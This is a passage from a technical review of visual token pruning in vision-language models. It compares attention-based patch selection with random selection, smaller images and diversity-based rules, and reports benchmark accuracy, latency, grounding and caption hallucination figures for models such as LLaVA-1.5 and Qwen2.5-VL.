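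Part of the accuracy loss comes from the model being pruned rather than the importance score. Without pruning, Qwen2.5-VL gets 84.8 on TextVQA and LLaVA-1.5 gets 58.2. When one token in nine remains, Qwen2.5-VL falls to 63.3 with VisionZip and 69.0 with ACPruner, while LLaVA-1.5 loses less than three points with VisionZip. A model that reads small text well can lose more accuracy when patches are removed, so the common LLaVA-1.5 tables understate how much pruning hurts newer models.

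### Measured savings in time

Zhang and colleagues timed VisPruner and FastV on POPE with a single A100 graphics processor.

| Model and tokens kept | Operations with VisPruner (trillions) | Time with VisPruner | Time with FastV | POPE score with VisPruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all 576 | 8.0 | 107 ms | 107 ms | 85.9 |
| 144 | 2.3 | 85 ms | 95 ms | 83.5 |
| 58 | 1.1 | 79 ms | 90 ms | 75.9 |
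| 29 | 0.8 | 78 ms | 89 ms | 67.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, all 2,880 | 43.6 | 313 ms | 313 ms | 86.8 |
| 720 | 11.5 | 120 ms | 148 ms | 86.5 |
| 290 | 5.7 | 87 ms | 117 ms | 81.2 |
| 145 | 3.8 | 78 ms | 112 ms | 74.8 |

The rows for all tokens show the unpruned models. The reported reduction in delay of about 75% is for LLaVA-NeXT. On LLaVA-1.5, cutting operations by 91% saves only 27% of the time, because pruning doesn't reduce the remaining delay below nearly 80 milliseconds. Going from 58 tokens to 29 saves one millisecond and lowers the POPE score by almost nine points. The best trade-off is on LLaVA-NeXT, the large-image model, where 720 tokens give almost the full score in well under half the time.

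VisPruner is faster than FastV when both keep the same number of image tokens because it prunes before the language model starts. Unlike FastV, it can also use FlashAttention inside the language model, but that explains little of the difference on LLaVA-1.5, where FlashAttention saved at most two milliseconds.

Selecting the tokens also takes time. Li and colleagues, using another graphics processor, measured 216 milliseconds per MME question for the unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 15 spent in the image encoder and 201 in the language model. With ACPruner and 64 tokens, the language model took 101 milliseconds and token selection took 10, for a total of 126. A plain CLS ranking would take less time than ACPruner's selection step. The 13-billion-parameter model gained more, going from 313 to 160 milliseconds, because it takes longer to process each token.

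All these benchmarks call for short answers, often a single word, which favours pruning. Takezoe and colleagues timed input processing separately from the whole run. With an average of 32 tokens, LearnPruner processed LLaVA-1.5's input 2.3 times as fast, but the whole run was only 1.5 times as fast because the time spent after the input stage hardly changed. The speed-up would therefore be much smaller for a user who asks for a long description of a picture than for one who asks whether it contains a dog.

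## Comparisons with random selection, pooling and smaller images

High retention alone doesn't show that CLS attention chose good patches, because a benchmark may be easy enough to pass with almost any patches. Researchers have checked this with baselines that ignore the image's content: random patches, evenly spaced patches, averages of neighbouring patches, or a smaller copy of the whole image.

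### Evenly spaced patches

*Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024) examined FastV, which ranks patches by text-to-image attention inside the language model, using a model that combined a SigLIP encoder with Llama 2. Dropping 75% of the patch tokens after the third layer lowered scores by 3.7% on a counting benchmark, 7.7% on GQA, 42% on TextVQA and 89% on RefCOCO, a grounding benchmark.

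They then replaced FastV's ranking with other rules, including one that keeps every second patch in each direction.

| Patches kept after layer 3 | Grounding (average of four datasets) | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest text-to-image attention (FastV) | 5.9 | 31.8 | 58.4 |
| The same, computed without position encoding | 16.7 | 41.6 | 61.2 |
| Evenly spaced | 28.0 | 41.4 | 61.8 |
| Attention without position encoding, plus some evenly spaced patches | 27.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 |

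On grounding, evenly spaced patches scored almost five times as high as the patches FastV kept. This is evidence against using text-to-image attention from early layers, which favours patches near the bottom of the image, a bias that CLS attention doesn't have. Endo and colleagues also ran an experiment that is relevant to every pruning method. They took the patches FastV had kept, mostly from the bottom of the image, and removed all the others before the language model started. Scores barely changed, so the early layers had not passed on much information from the dropped patches. Most of the questions could be answered from the bottom of the image. When the model was given no image, most scores fell substantially, so these benchmarks require an image but not much detail from it.

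### Shrinking the image

The number of patch tokens grows with the area of the image, so halving its width and height removes 75% of them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, compared this with four pruning methods on Qwen2-VL-7B. To remove a share C of the tokens, they divided each side by D, where

1/D² = 1 − C

The test needs a model that accepts images of almost any size, because LLaVA-1.5 would enlarge a shrunken image back to 336 × 336 pixels and save no computation. The table gives average retention over eight benchmarks. DART, the only method in it not described above, drops tokens that nearly duplicate others.

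| Tokens removed | Smaller image | VisionZip | PruMerge+ | FastV | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.0% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| 88.9% | 77.6% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| 93.75% | 71.0% | 62.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| 96% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 54.5% | 58.3% |
| 99% | 55.4% | 47.3% | 37.4% | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The smaller image performs better at every budget. These results don't test CLS attention itself, because Qwen2-VL's encoder has no CLS token and VisionZip ranks its patches by the attention they receive.

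The averages also obscure sharply conflicting results on the two benchmarks that depend most on reading. Without pruning, Qwen2-VL scores 81.6 on ChartQA and 80.7 on OCRBench, which tests text recognition.

| Tokens removed | ChartQA, smaller image | ChartQA, VisionZip | OCRBench, smaller image | OCRBench, VisionZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65.0 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 42.1 |
| 88.9% | 24.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 25.1 |
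| 93.75% | 12.7 | 28.0 | 40.3 | 15.9 |

When 88.9% of the tokens are removed, VisionZip scores about twice as high as the smaller image on ChartQA and about half as high on OCRBench. Charts are largely blank, so a pruning method can keep the labels at full resolution, whereas shrinking the chart to a third of its width makes them illegible. On OCRBench, text probably fills more of the image, so removing patches also removes letters. DART scores 41.0 on OCRBench with the same number of tokens, 16 points above VisionZip, so part of VisionZip's loss comes from its choice of patches.

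OCRBench also accounts for more than half of the smaller image's six-point lead over VisionZip at a 75% cut. Without it, the smaller image averages about 92.5% and VisionZip about 89.6%, which is still a poor result for a method that analyses the image before deciding what to drop.

Shrinking the image saves time in the encoder too, unlike pruning at the encoder's output. Liao and colleagues' rough timings over all eight benchmarks were 30,566 seconds for the full model, 25,200 for DART with a quarter of the tokens and 17,452 for the smaller image. DART computes its own measure of duplication, so ranking tokens by attention alone might be faster.

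### Easy and difficult questions

Liao and colleagues suspected that most benchmark questions are too easy to distinguish between pruning methods. Their framework, VTC-Bench, discards the questions that Qwen2-VL gets wrong at full resolution. It labels the remaining questions difficult if the model gets them wrong from the smaller image, and easy if the model still gets them right.

The difficult questions tend to require several small details. One asks for the wettest month in Christchurch, which means comparing twelve values on a chart, and another asks how many kinds of fruit are in a bowl. An easy one asks what is at the top of a food web. Brightness, contrast, colourfulness and image size were about the same for difficult and easy questions.

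With 75% of the tokens removed, VisionZip correctly answered 87.2% of the easy questions and 49.8% of the difficult ones, averaged over the benchmarks. Liao and colleagues conclude that the difficult questions require advanced methods because the smaller image gets none of them right, but the difficult set contains only questions that the smaller image got wrong. Suppose the full model answers 100 questions correctly, a smaller image preserves 80 of those answers and a pruning method preserves 75, with unrelated errors. The pruning method will get 15 of the 20 questions that the smaller image missed, and so win 15 to 0 on the difficult set despite being worse overall. If the questions were split by the pruning method's errors instead, the smaller image would win 20 to 0.

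The split is more useful for comparing pruning methods. On ChartQA with 75% of image tokens removed, VisionZip leads FastV by 8.8 points over all questions and by 16.2 points over the difficult ones. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, however, FastV is slightly ahead on the difficult questions at 75% removal (51.1% against 49.8%), while VisionZip leads at 88.9% removal (43.4% against 38.9%). The easy questions provide stronger evidence against using received attention as a score. VisionZip got about one in eight of them wrong, although a quarter-size copy of the image was enough to answer them all.

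### Grounding and general benchmarks

*Bifocal* compares ten pruning methods on 14 benchmarks in five groups: general questions, reasoning, reading text and documents, naming objects that aren't there, and grounding. It reports one average across the first four groups and a separate one for grounding. A grounding answer is correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. The table shows retention for seven of the methods, and for *Bifocal*'s own, on three models. A dash means the comparison has no figure.

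| Method | LLaVA-1.5, 192 tokens: general | Grounding | LLaVA-NeXT, about 640 tokens: general | Grounding | Qwen2.5-VL, 25% of tokens: general | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPrune | 98.1% | 10.6% | 93.7% | 36.9% | 85.1% | 67.9% |
| EADP | 96.7% | 14.0% | 88.4% | 41.1% | 86.8% | 67.9% |
| SID | 93.9% | 9.5% | 89.5% | 40.7% | – | – |
| VisionZip | 97.5% | – | 93.4% | 10.1% | 84.8% | 69.9% |
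| DART | 96.2% | 60.2% | – | – | 80.3% | 29.9% |
| VLM-Pruner | 97.2% | 81.9% | – | – | 90.3% | 49.1% |
| Nüwa | 96.7% | 103.6% | 93.5% | 72.8% | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| Bifocal | 98.5% | 111.0% | 99.1% | 90.7% | 94.9% | 90.2% |

When they keep a third of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, HiPrune, EADP and SID retain 93.9% to 98.1% of general performance but only 9.5% to 14.0% of grounding performance. The general benchmarks are lenient, since random patches or plain pooling also retain most of the score on ordinary questions about a picture. Pruning also hurts text reading. Nüwa, the best of the rival methods on grounding, fell from 314 to 152 on OCRBench when it kept 64 tokens.

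Poor choice of patches can't fully explain the grounding collapse on LLaVA-1.5. In another of *Bifocal*'s tests, the same model kept 144 patches, half chosen by CLS attention and half by similarity to the question. It scored 51.8 on RefCOCO's testA set, while HiPrune scored 5.5 on the same set with 192 patches.

The numbering of the tokens is one possible cause. LLaVA's language model can tell where a patch was only from its place in the sequence. If a method keeps every third patch and renumbers them from 1, patch 480, at the end of row 20 in the 24-row grid, becomes number 160, which normally belongs to row 7. A box based on that number would be far too high in the image, but the answer to whether the picture contains a dog would hardly be affected. *Bifocal* doesn't test this explanation, though the explanation would fit the much smaller losses of the same methods on Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's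 grounding scores may therefore be weak evidence about CLS attention itself.

### What a score blind to the question misses

The 144-patch test is part of a more direct comparison. *Bifocal* fixes the budget at a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's tokens and ranks patches either by CLS attention, which depends only on the image, or by their similarity to the average word vector of the question. It compares these rankings with random selection and an even split of the budget on 20 benchmark sets.

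The two rankings kept mostly different patches. CLS attention did better on reading text and documents, similarity to the question did better on grounding, and the gap was much smaller on the general benchmarks. The even split came close to the better of the two in almost every case. Text stands out in an image whatever the user asks, but a grounding phrase may refer to one of several people who stand out equally.

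A deletion test on grounding gives evidence of which patches the full model relies on. It starts with all 576 tokens and removes equal numbers of patches, chosen by similarity to the question, by CLS attention or at random. Removing a few patches at random had little effect. Removing those most similar to the question made accuracy drop sharply, usually faster than removing those with the highest CLS attention. Once about half of the tokens were gone, accuracy was similar under the two rankings, presumably because so much of the image was missing.

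*Bifocal* also compares each ranking with the language model's attention to the patches while it answers. CLS attention agreed with the model's attention better on every task, with a rank correlation of about 0.74 on reading tasks and 0.38 on grounding. Similarity to the question correlated only slightly with it on grounding and negatively on the other tasks. Yet on grounding, removing the patches picked by similarity to the question did more damage than removing those picked by CLS attention. Agreement between two attention maps is therefore weak evidence that either shows what the model uses.

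Published examples show the same problem in individual images. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViTCoP*, asked LLaVA-1.5 what was written on the poster at the upper left of a picture of a sports court. The full model answered "Jackson Fine". With VisionZip, which kept many patches of the player and the court, the model answered "National Masters". It gave the same wrong answer with SparseVLM, which does use the question. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, asked for the brand name on a calculator, and a pruning method that uses only the image kept the prominent parts of the calculator and dropped the name. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate a failure, so they don't show how common it is.

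Using the question too early also causes errors, because matching patches to the question's words is not the same as understanding it. In one of *Bifocal*'s examples, a user asks about a bottle that isn't in the picture. The model wrongly answers that there is one when patches are chosen by similarity to the question, but answers correctly when they are chosen by CLS attention.

Kang and colleagues measured at which layers the question becomes useful. They divided each image into eight regions, hid one region at a time from the unpruned model and recorded how much less likely the correct answer became. They then compared these effects with text-to-image attention at each layer. The match was weak in early layers and much stronger in the middle ones. There, attention from the actual question also matched better than attention from a different question about the same image, so the language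 model was locating what the question asked about.

Their pruning method therefore ranks patches by encoder attention, keeps more than the final budget allows, and then prunes to the budget using text-to-image attention halfway through the language model. For an image with 1,000 tokens and a budget of 200, it would keep 360 tokens until the midpoint. The table compares the method with VisPruner on Qwen3-VL-8B, with 80% of the tokens removed.

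| Benchmark | No pruning | VisPruner | Encoder attention, then the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 83.5 | 54.4 | 75.2 |
| TextVQA | 83.0 | 67.9 | 80.5 |
| NoCaps (describing a photograph) | 63.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

VisPruner loses almost nothing on NoCaps, where the instruction doesn't single out any part of the image, but it loses 29 points on ChartQA. Kang and colleagues' method gets some advantage from the extra tokens it keeps in the first half of the language model, so they ran a control with the same extra tokens up to the midpoint. From there, the control kept the patches that encoder attention had ranked highest. The version that used the question did substantially better, so the extra tokens alone don't explain most of the benefit.

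*When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B no tested method beat random pruning from layer 21 onwards on MME, or from layer 24 onwards on TextVQA. By those layers, the language model has probably extracted most of the image information it uses.

### Keeping exactly the target's patches

If poor ranking were the whole problem in grounding, using the true box to select patches could solve it. *Bifocal* tests this on RefCOCO testA. Every pruned version in the table keeps 144 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, and the mixed versions take 80 patches from the target.

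| Tokens kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 576 patches | 64.5 |
| 144 patches, half by CLS attention and half by the question | 51.8 |
| 144 patches on the target | 39.1 |
| 80 patches, plus 64 around the target's edge | 42.5 |
| 80 patches, plus 64 at random | 54.5 |
| 80 patches, plus 64 evenly spaced | 55.0 |
| 144 pooled tokens and no original patches | 44.6 |
| 80 patches, plus 64 copies of the image's average token | 56.6 |
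| 80 patches, plus 64 pooled tokens | 63.0 |

Keeping exactly the patches that show the object scores 39.1. This is lower than keeping an imperfect selection spread over the image, and lower than pooling all the patches, which averages each block of the grid into one token. A model given only the object has no surroundings to locate it by, and it may be unable to detect where the object ends. Adding 64 random patches from the whole image raises the score by 15 points.

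The 64 copies of the average token differ only in position, yet they help slightly more than 64 real patches on an even grid. The model seems to need tokens spread across the whole image, almost regardless of their content. Replacing each copy with the average of its own block adds another 6.4 points and brings the score close to the unpruned model's.

Better ranking alone therefore can't close the grounding gap, at least if the ranking favors patches on the target. The 63.0 isn't achievable in practice because it uses the true box, but mixing original and pooled tokens also helps practical methods. When *Bifocal* combined VisionZip's selection with question-based patches and pooled tokens under the same total budget, LLaVA-1.5's average on RefCOCO rose from 26.4 to 41.5, while TextVQA stayed at about 44.5.

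### How good one fixed selection can be

Grounding is an extreme case, and for question answering a better choice of patches could still recover most of the loss. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) searched for the best patches of each image. A stronger AI model wrote about 34 questions and answers per image. Starting from no patches, the search repeatedly added the patch that most raised the probability of the correct answers, using a new random fifth of the questions at each step. The search took about half an hour per image on a graphics processor, so it measures what is possible but is too slow for practical use.

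This gives one selection per image, which is used for every question, so like CLS attention it doesn't depend on what the user asks. With 20% of the tokens, it retained 96.2% on a test of 180 images, compared with 83.5% for the best existing method. Three runs with different random seeds averaged 93.4%, so the first figure is probably slightly high by chance. When Cho and colleagues removed the written questions that overlapped with the test questions, retention was 91.4%.

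A broad selection of patches can therefore be enough to answer many different questions, and selections made with existing scores fall far short of it. The gains were largest on documents, charts and diagrams, where methods that rank by encoder attention lose the most. But the search used a list of likely questions, which isn't available to those methods, and the nine benchmarks didn't include grounding.

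## Studies of which patches are kept

A pruned model's accuracy reflects the whole set of kept patches. Several studies examine the patches more directly, for instance by removing some of them from the full model or by counting how many of the same patches two methods keep.

### Agreement with the language model's attention

*Bifocal* reports a positive rank correlation between CLS attention and the language model's attention on all 18 tasks tested, about 0.38 on grounding tasks and 0.74 on reading tasks. For at least 92% of the examples in each task, CLS attention matched the language model's attention better than similarity to the question did.

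A correlation between two rankings of 576 patches depends heavily on the hundreds of patches that neither ranking puts near the top. The rankings can both place sky and pavement patches low and still differ on the best 64, which are the ones a pruning method needs to identify.

The reference measure is also attention, so it may share the faults of the score it is meant to check. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found that high-norm background tokens draw attention in the language model as well as in the encoder. A patch of sky can therefore rank high by both measures and raise the correlation, whether or not it affects the answer.

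### How much one patch changes the answer

Changing the input gives better evidence than comparing two attention maps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RI-Prune*, did this for models that answer multiple-choice questions about several images at once. They recorded the logit (the raw score before softmax) that the model gave to the correct option. To remove a patch token, they replaced it with a vector of zeros and left the others in their places. With ℓ for the logit, each patch k gets two scores:

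Leave-One-In(k) = ℓ(only patch k) − ℓ(no patches)

Leave-One-Deletion(k) = ℓ(all patches) − ℓ(all patches except k)

If the logit is 4 with no patches and 7 with patch k alone, the Leave-One-In score is 3. If the logit is 10 with all patches and 9.5 without patch k, the Leave-One-Deletion score is 0.5. A patch gets a high Leave-One-In score if it is useful by itself, and a high Leave-One-Deletion score if it has useful information that the other patches lack.

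Lee and colleagues added up the scores of the patches that each pruning method kept and subtracted the total for a random set of the same size. With 4.6% of the patches kept, VisionZip and FastV did only slightly better than random on both benchmarks. Their own method, RI-Prune, did much better. It ranks patches partly by their similarity to the question's words and to regions of the other images, and doesn't use attention.

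The researchers conclude that attention is a weak proxy for a patch's importance, but their results are less direct evidence against CLS attention, because none of the three models in the study has a CLS token in its encoder and VisionZip had to rank patches by received attention instead. VisionZip's patches also gave clearly higher accuracy than random ones. On Qwen2.5-VL, averaged over four multi-image benchmarks, the unpruned model scored 63.1, RI-Prune 50.7, VisionZip 46.8 and random selection 40.1. On LLaVA-OneVision, VisionZip and RI-Prune were practically tied at the smallest budget (45.7 and 45.4).

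Part of this mismatch may come from adding up the effects of single patches. Suppose the bus has its route number on the front and on the side, and the logit is 4 with neither patch and 10 with either or both. Each patch has a Leave-One-In score of 6, so the scores add up to 12, but the two patches together raise the logit by only 6. Their Leave-One-Deletion scores are both 0, although removing both patches would lower the logit by 6. So a method can score well on the first measure by keeping near-copies, while the second measure leaves out information that appears twice.

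Replacing tokens with zeros is probably a smaller problem. *Beyond Correlation* (2026) compared zeroing patches with deleting them on 200 questions about photographs, using 32 sampled patches for each. The two methods ranked the patches similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. However, the comparison removed one patch at a time from a full image, while the Leave-One-In test zeroes every patch but one, which is a much stranger input.

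Both scores also measure how much each patch helps the model give the correct answer, even when the model gives a different one. When the model is wrong, the patches it relied on to reach its answer therefore get low or negative scores.

### Removing the patches with the most attention

Song and colleagues ran a simpler test with LLaVA-1.5 on GQA. They removed groups of patches, either those with the most encoder attention or the same number chosen at random.

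| Patches left | Most-attended patches removed | Random patches removed |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| 448 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| 320 | 54.1 | 60.6 |
| 192 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| 64 | 38.7 | 55.2 |

In LLaVA-1.5, removing the 128 most-attended patches lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing 128 random ones lowers it by 0.5. This is evidence that the model relies more on the patches its encoder attends to than on an average patch, which supports using CLS attention as a measure of importance.

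The patches with the highest CLS attention are not necessarily the best ones to keep. In the same paper, keeping the 64 patches with the highest CLS attention gave a score of 55.6 on GQA, compared with 55.2 for 64 random patches and 38.7 for the 64 with the lowest attention. On this benchmark, CLS attention is good for finding patches the model can do without, but its top 64 are hardly better than a random sample. Random patches cover the whole scene, whereas those with the highest attention may cover a few parts of it many times. On TextVQA, however, CLS attention beat random selection by more than six points.

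### Stability under small changes to the image

Song and colleagues also tested whether the attention ranking survives image changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different padding colour, mild noise or a slightly lower resolution. These changes barely affected the unpruned model. Its GQA score was 61.9 on the original images and 62.0 to 62.3 on the altered ones, and the correctness of 94.4% to 95.7% of its answers didn't change. The ranking changed more, with only 70% of the 64 patches that received the most attention still in the top 64 afterwards.

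In the published examples, the patches on players, the ball and banners kept their attention, and most of the movement was among less informative regions. The researchers measured this for each patch with

uᵢ = σᵢ / μᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the patch's attention over the altered copies. A patch with scores of 0.010, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.010 has u = 0.07. One with scores of 0.002, 0.018, 0.004 and 0.016 has the same mean but u = 0.71, and a single run of the encoder could put it at the top or near the bottom.

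They then compared two groups of patches with similar average attention, one stable and one unstable. Removing the unstable group did less damage. A single attention map therefore mixes patches that consistently get high attention with patches that happened to get it on that copy of the image, and the weights alone don't distinguish them.

CoRePruner's correction takes a lot of extra computation for a small gain. It multiplies each patch's score by 1/(1 + u), which raised accuracy at 64 tokens by 0.3 points on TextVQA and 0.4 on GQA. To estimate u, the encoder has to process four altered copies of every image, which brought the total time on LLaVA-NeXT to 233 milliseconds, compared with 109 for VisPruner and 323 for the unpruned model.

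### Different patches, similar accuracy

Song and colleagues next compared the patches chosen by CLS attention with those chosen by CDPruner's rule, which selects a varied set relevant to the question. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Benchmark | 128 tokens: CLS attention | Diversity | Overlap | 64 tokens: CLS attention | Diversity | Overlap |
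|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 52.8 | 52.6 | 0.39 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 0.26 |
| VQAv2 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 0.34 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 0.20 |
| MMBench, English | 62.5 | 63.1 | 0.39 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 0.22 |
| GQA | 58.5 | 59.8 | 0.30 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 0.18 |

Two sets of 64 patches share about 20 patches at an overlap of 0.18 and about 26 at an overlap of 0.26. Two random sets would share about seven. The two rules therefore agree more than expected by chance, but each set lacks well over half of the other's patches.

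As with CLS-selected and random patches, neither full set is necessary for an answer that the model gets right from both. The 20 shared patches could still provide most of the evidence, and Song and colleagues don't report running the model on those alone, which would test this. Random patches overlap even less with the CLS selection and still give good results, so a small indispensable core is less likely.

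The overlap also depends on the question. In the published examples, it was 0.24 to 0.31 for questions about a prominent object, such as a surfer, a cow or an aeroplane, and 0.07 to 0.15 for questions about something in the background, such as a utensil hanging from a hook. CLS attention picks the same patches whatever the question, so the overlap changes because the question-dependent rule picks different ones.

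Methods with similar average scores can still get different questions right. On GQA with 64 tokens, a version of CoRePruner that used only diversity scored 58.7 and a version that used only attention scored 56.0. The diversity version alone was right on 8.1% of the questions and the attention version alone on 5.3%, so they disagreed on 13.4%. Two runs of the attention version with different altered images disagreed on only 2.4%.

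The sets seem to preserve different information, though perhaps not as much as these figures suggest. At least one of the two versions was right on 64.0% of the questions, compared with 61.9% for the unpruned model, so some of the correct answers are to questions the model misses with every patch available. A few of those are presumably luck.

### Near-duplicates among the kept patches

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, measured how closely attention follows similarity in LLaVA-1.5's encoder. For each patch, they found the patches with the most similar vectors and calculated the standard deviation of those neighbours' attention scores. They averaged this over all patches to get σ_local and compared it with σ_global, the standard deviation over the whole image:

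C = 1 − σ_local / σ_global

If scores vary by 0.004 across the image but by only 0.001 among similar patches, C is 0.75. They found that C was low in the first layers and much higher in the deep layers, where pruning methods usually take their scores.

The attention formula partly explains this. Patches with nearly equal vectors have nearly equal keys, so the CLS token gives them nearly equal weights. That is reasonable for a measure of importance, because equally informative patches should score the same. It becomes a problem when a top-k rule selects patches by score, because the rule tends to keep or drop a whole cluster of similar patches together.

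Baek, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePruner*, put a number on the redundancy of the sets that pruning methods keep. They stacked the kept tokens into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the tokens vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With qᵢ for each singular value divided by their total, the effective rank is

erank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, the effective rank falls to about 2.6. With 64 tokens kept on POPE, the effective rank was 10.9 for PruMerge+, 14.0 for VisionZip, 14.4 for VisPruner and 21.8 for DivPrune, which ignores attention. VisionZip and VisPruner both reserve part of their budget for variety, so that part added less variety than one might expect. A few nearly identical background tokens with very large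 norms could also lower the effective rank, because they add one large singular value.

Baek and colleagues tested the effect of this redundancy by going down the CLS ranking and skipping any patch too similar to one already chosen. With no skipping, the chosen patches had an effective rank of 14.4 on POPE and the model scored 77.5. As they made the rule stricter, the effective rank rose to 20.5 and the score to 86.1, slightly above the unpruned model's 85.9. Because the ranking stayed the same, much of CLS attention's weakness on POPE comes from how the top-k rule uses the attention scores. On ScienceQA, however, the same change lowered the model's score from 69.1 to 68.5.

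### Captions that name absent objects

The choice of patches also affects a model's open-ended descriptions. Baek and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe photographs from CHAIR, a test that compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those annotated in the photograph. All the pruned versions kept 64 tokens.

| Patches kept | Captions that name an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent | Annotated objects mentioned (recall) | Words per caption |
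|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 51.0% | 13.9% | 78.7% | 101.4 |
| FasterVLM (CLS attention) | 45.4% | 13.5% | 69.3% | 94.0 |
| VisPruner (CLS attention, then diversity) | 49.8% | 15.0% | 72.6% | 96.7 |
| Half CLS attention, half DivPrune | 46.2% | 14.5% | 73.7% | 95.5 |
| DivPrune (diversity) | 57.4% | 18.0% | 76.4% | 101.1 |

With FasterVLM, the model named absent objects in fewer captions than it did with every patch available. The captions named fewer objects, so each had fewer chances to be wrong. The share of mentioned objects that were absent barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.5%, while recall fell by more than nine points. If every mention has an independent 13.5% chance of being an error, a caption that names five objects contains an error 52% of the time, and one that names four contains an error 44% of the time. The drop in captions with errors is therefore weak evidence that CLS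 attention removes misleading patches.

DivPrune did increase hallucination. Its recall was only 2.3 points below the unpruned model's, but 18.0% of the objects it mentioned were not in the image. In one example, its caption was broader and more speculative than FasterVLM's and included objects that weren't there. Perhaps scattered patches give the model hints of many things without enough of their surroundings to identify them. The test may also exaggerate the problem, since it counts any real object that the annotators left out as an error, and a broader caption is more likely to mention one.

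These results appear to contradict those on POPE, another hallucination test, where DivPrune scored 85.5 and FasterVLM 77.4 with the same budget. On POPE, a model that is missing an object's patches loses points for denying that the object is there. In a caption, it can leave the object out, which lowers only its recall.

Baek and colleagues link hallucination to the variety of the kept patches, but effective rank, their measure of variety, doesn't track hallucination closely. PruMerge+ had the lowest effective rank of the methods they measured, yet 15.6% of the objects in its captions were absent from the image, more than for FasterVLM or VisPruner. Replacing a quarter of DivPrune's patches with high-attention ones lowered the effective rank from 21.1 to 15.0. Replacing three quarters instead of a quarter lowered it only to 13.6, but reduced the share of captions with an absent object from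 50.8% to 45.2%. High-attention patches therefore seem to make captions more cautious in some way beyond their effect on variety.

### Simple and crowded images

Baek and colleagues also asked which images suit which rule. They measured an image's complexity by the effective rank of all 576 of its patch tokens and by the entropy of its CLS attention, which is the logarithm of the effective number of attended patches. An entropy of 4.39 corresponds to about 81 patches and 4.90 to about 134. The table orders eight tasks by effective rank and gives the scores after pruning to 64 tokens. All the tasks except ScienceQA and POPE are parts of MME.

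| Task | Attention entropy | Effective rank | CLS attention | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating text | 4.39 | 49 | 100 | 80 |
| Calculation | 4.47 | 58 | 55 | 40 |
| ScienceQA | 4.45 | 74 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading text | 4.61 | 78 | 140 | 130 |
| Counting | 4.82 | 102 | 120 | 140 |
| Recognizing scenes | 4.86 | 103 | 157 | 168 |
| POPE | 4.87 | 106 | 77.4 | 86.0 |
| Position | 4.90 | 109 | 105 | 111 |

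CLS attention did better on all four tasks with simple images, which have a plain background and a few important items, and diversity did better on all four with crowded images. Some of the gaps are very small, however. The translation, calculation and text-reading tasks have only 40 questions each, so a ten-point gap can come from two answers. ScienceQA has many more questions, but its scores hardly change under any pruning method. POPE therefore gives the strongest single result, and it supports the part of the claim about crowded images.

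The tasks differ in their questions as well as their images. Reading a line of text requires detail from one region, while counting requires finding every instance of an object, so the type of question could produce the same pattern even if image complexity had no effect.

A better test varies the selection rule by image within the same benchmarks. Baek and colleagues modified VisPruner to choose more patches by attention in simple images and more by diversity in crowded ones. At 64 tokens, its average retention over four benchmarks rose from 92.8% to 93.8%. When they reversed the rule, it fell to 91.8%. BAT, which also mixes the two criteria, rose from 93.9% to 94.9% with the rule and fell to 92.0% with its reverse. Image complexity therefore matters, but adjusting for it raises retention by about one percentage point.

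They compared the two measures in their own pruning method, using each to decide how strictly to skip similar patches. The results were almost the same. At 64 tokens, retention was 95.8% with the entropy of CLS attention and 96.0% with effective rank. The entropy of the attention map is therefore a usable estimate of how reliable the map's ranking of patches is, and it requires almost no extra computation.
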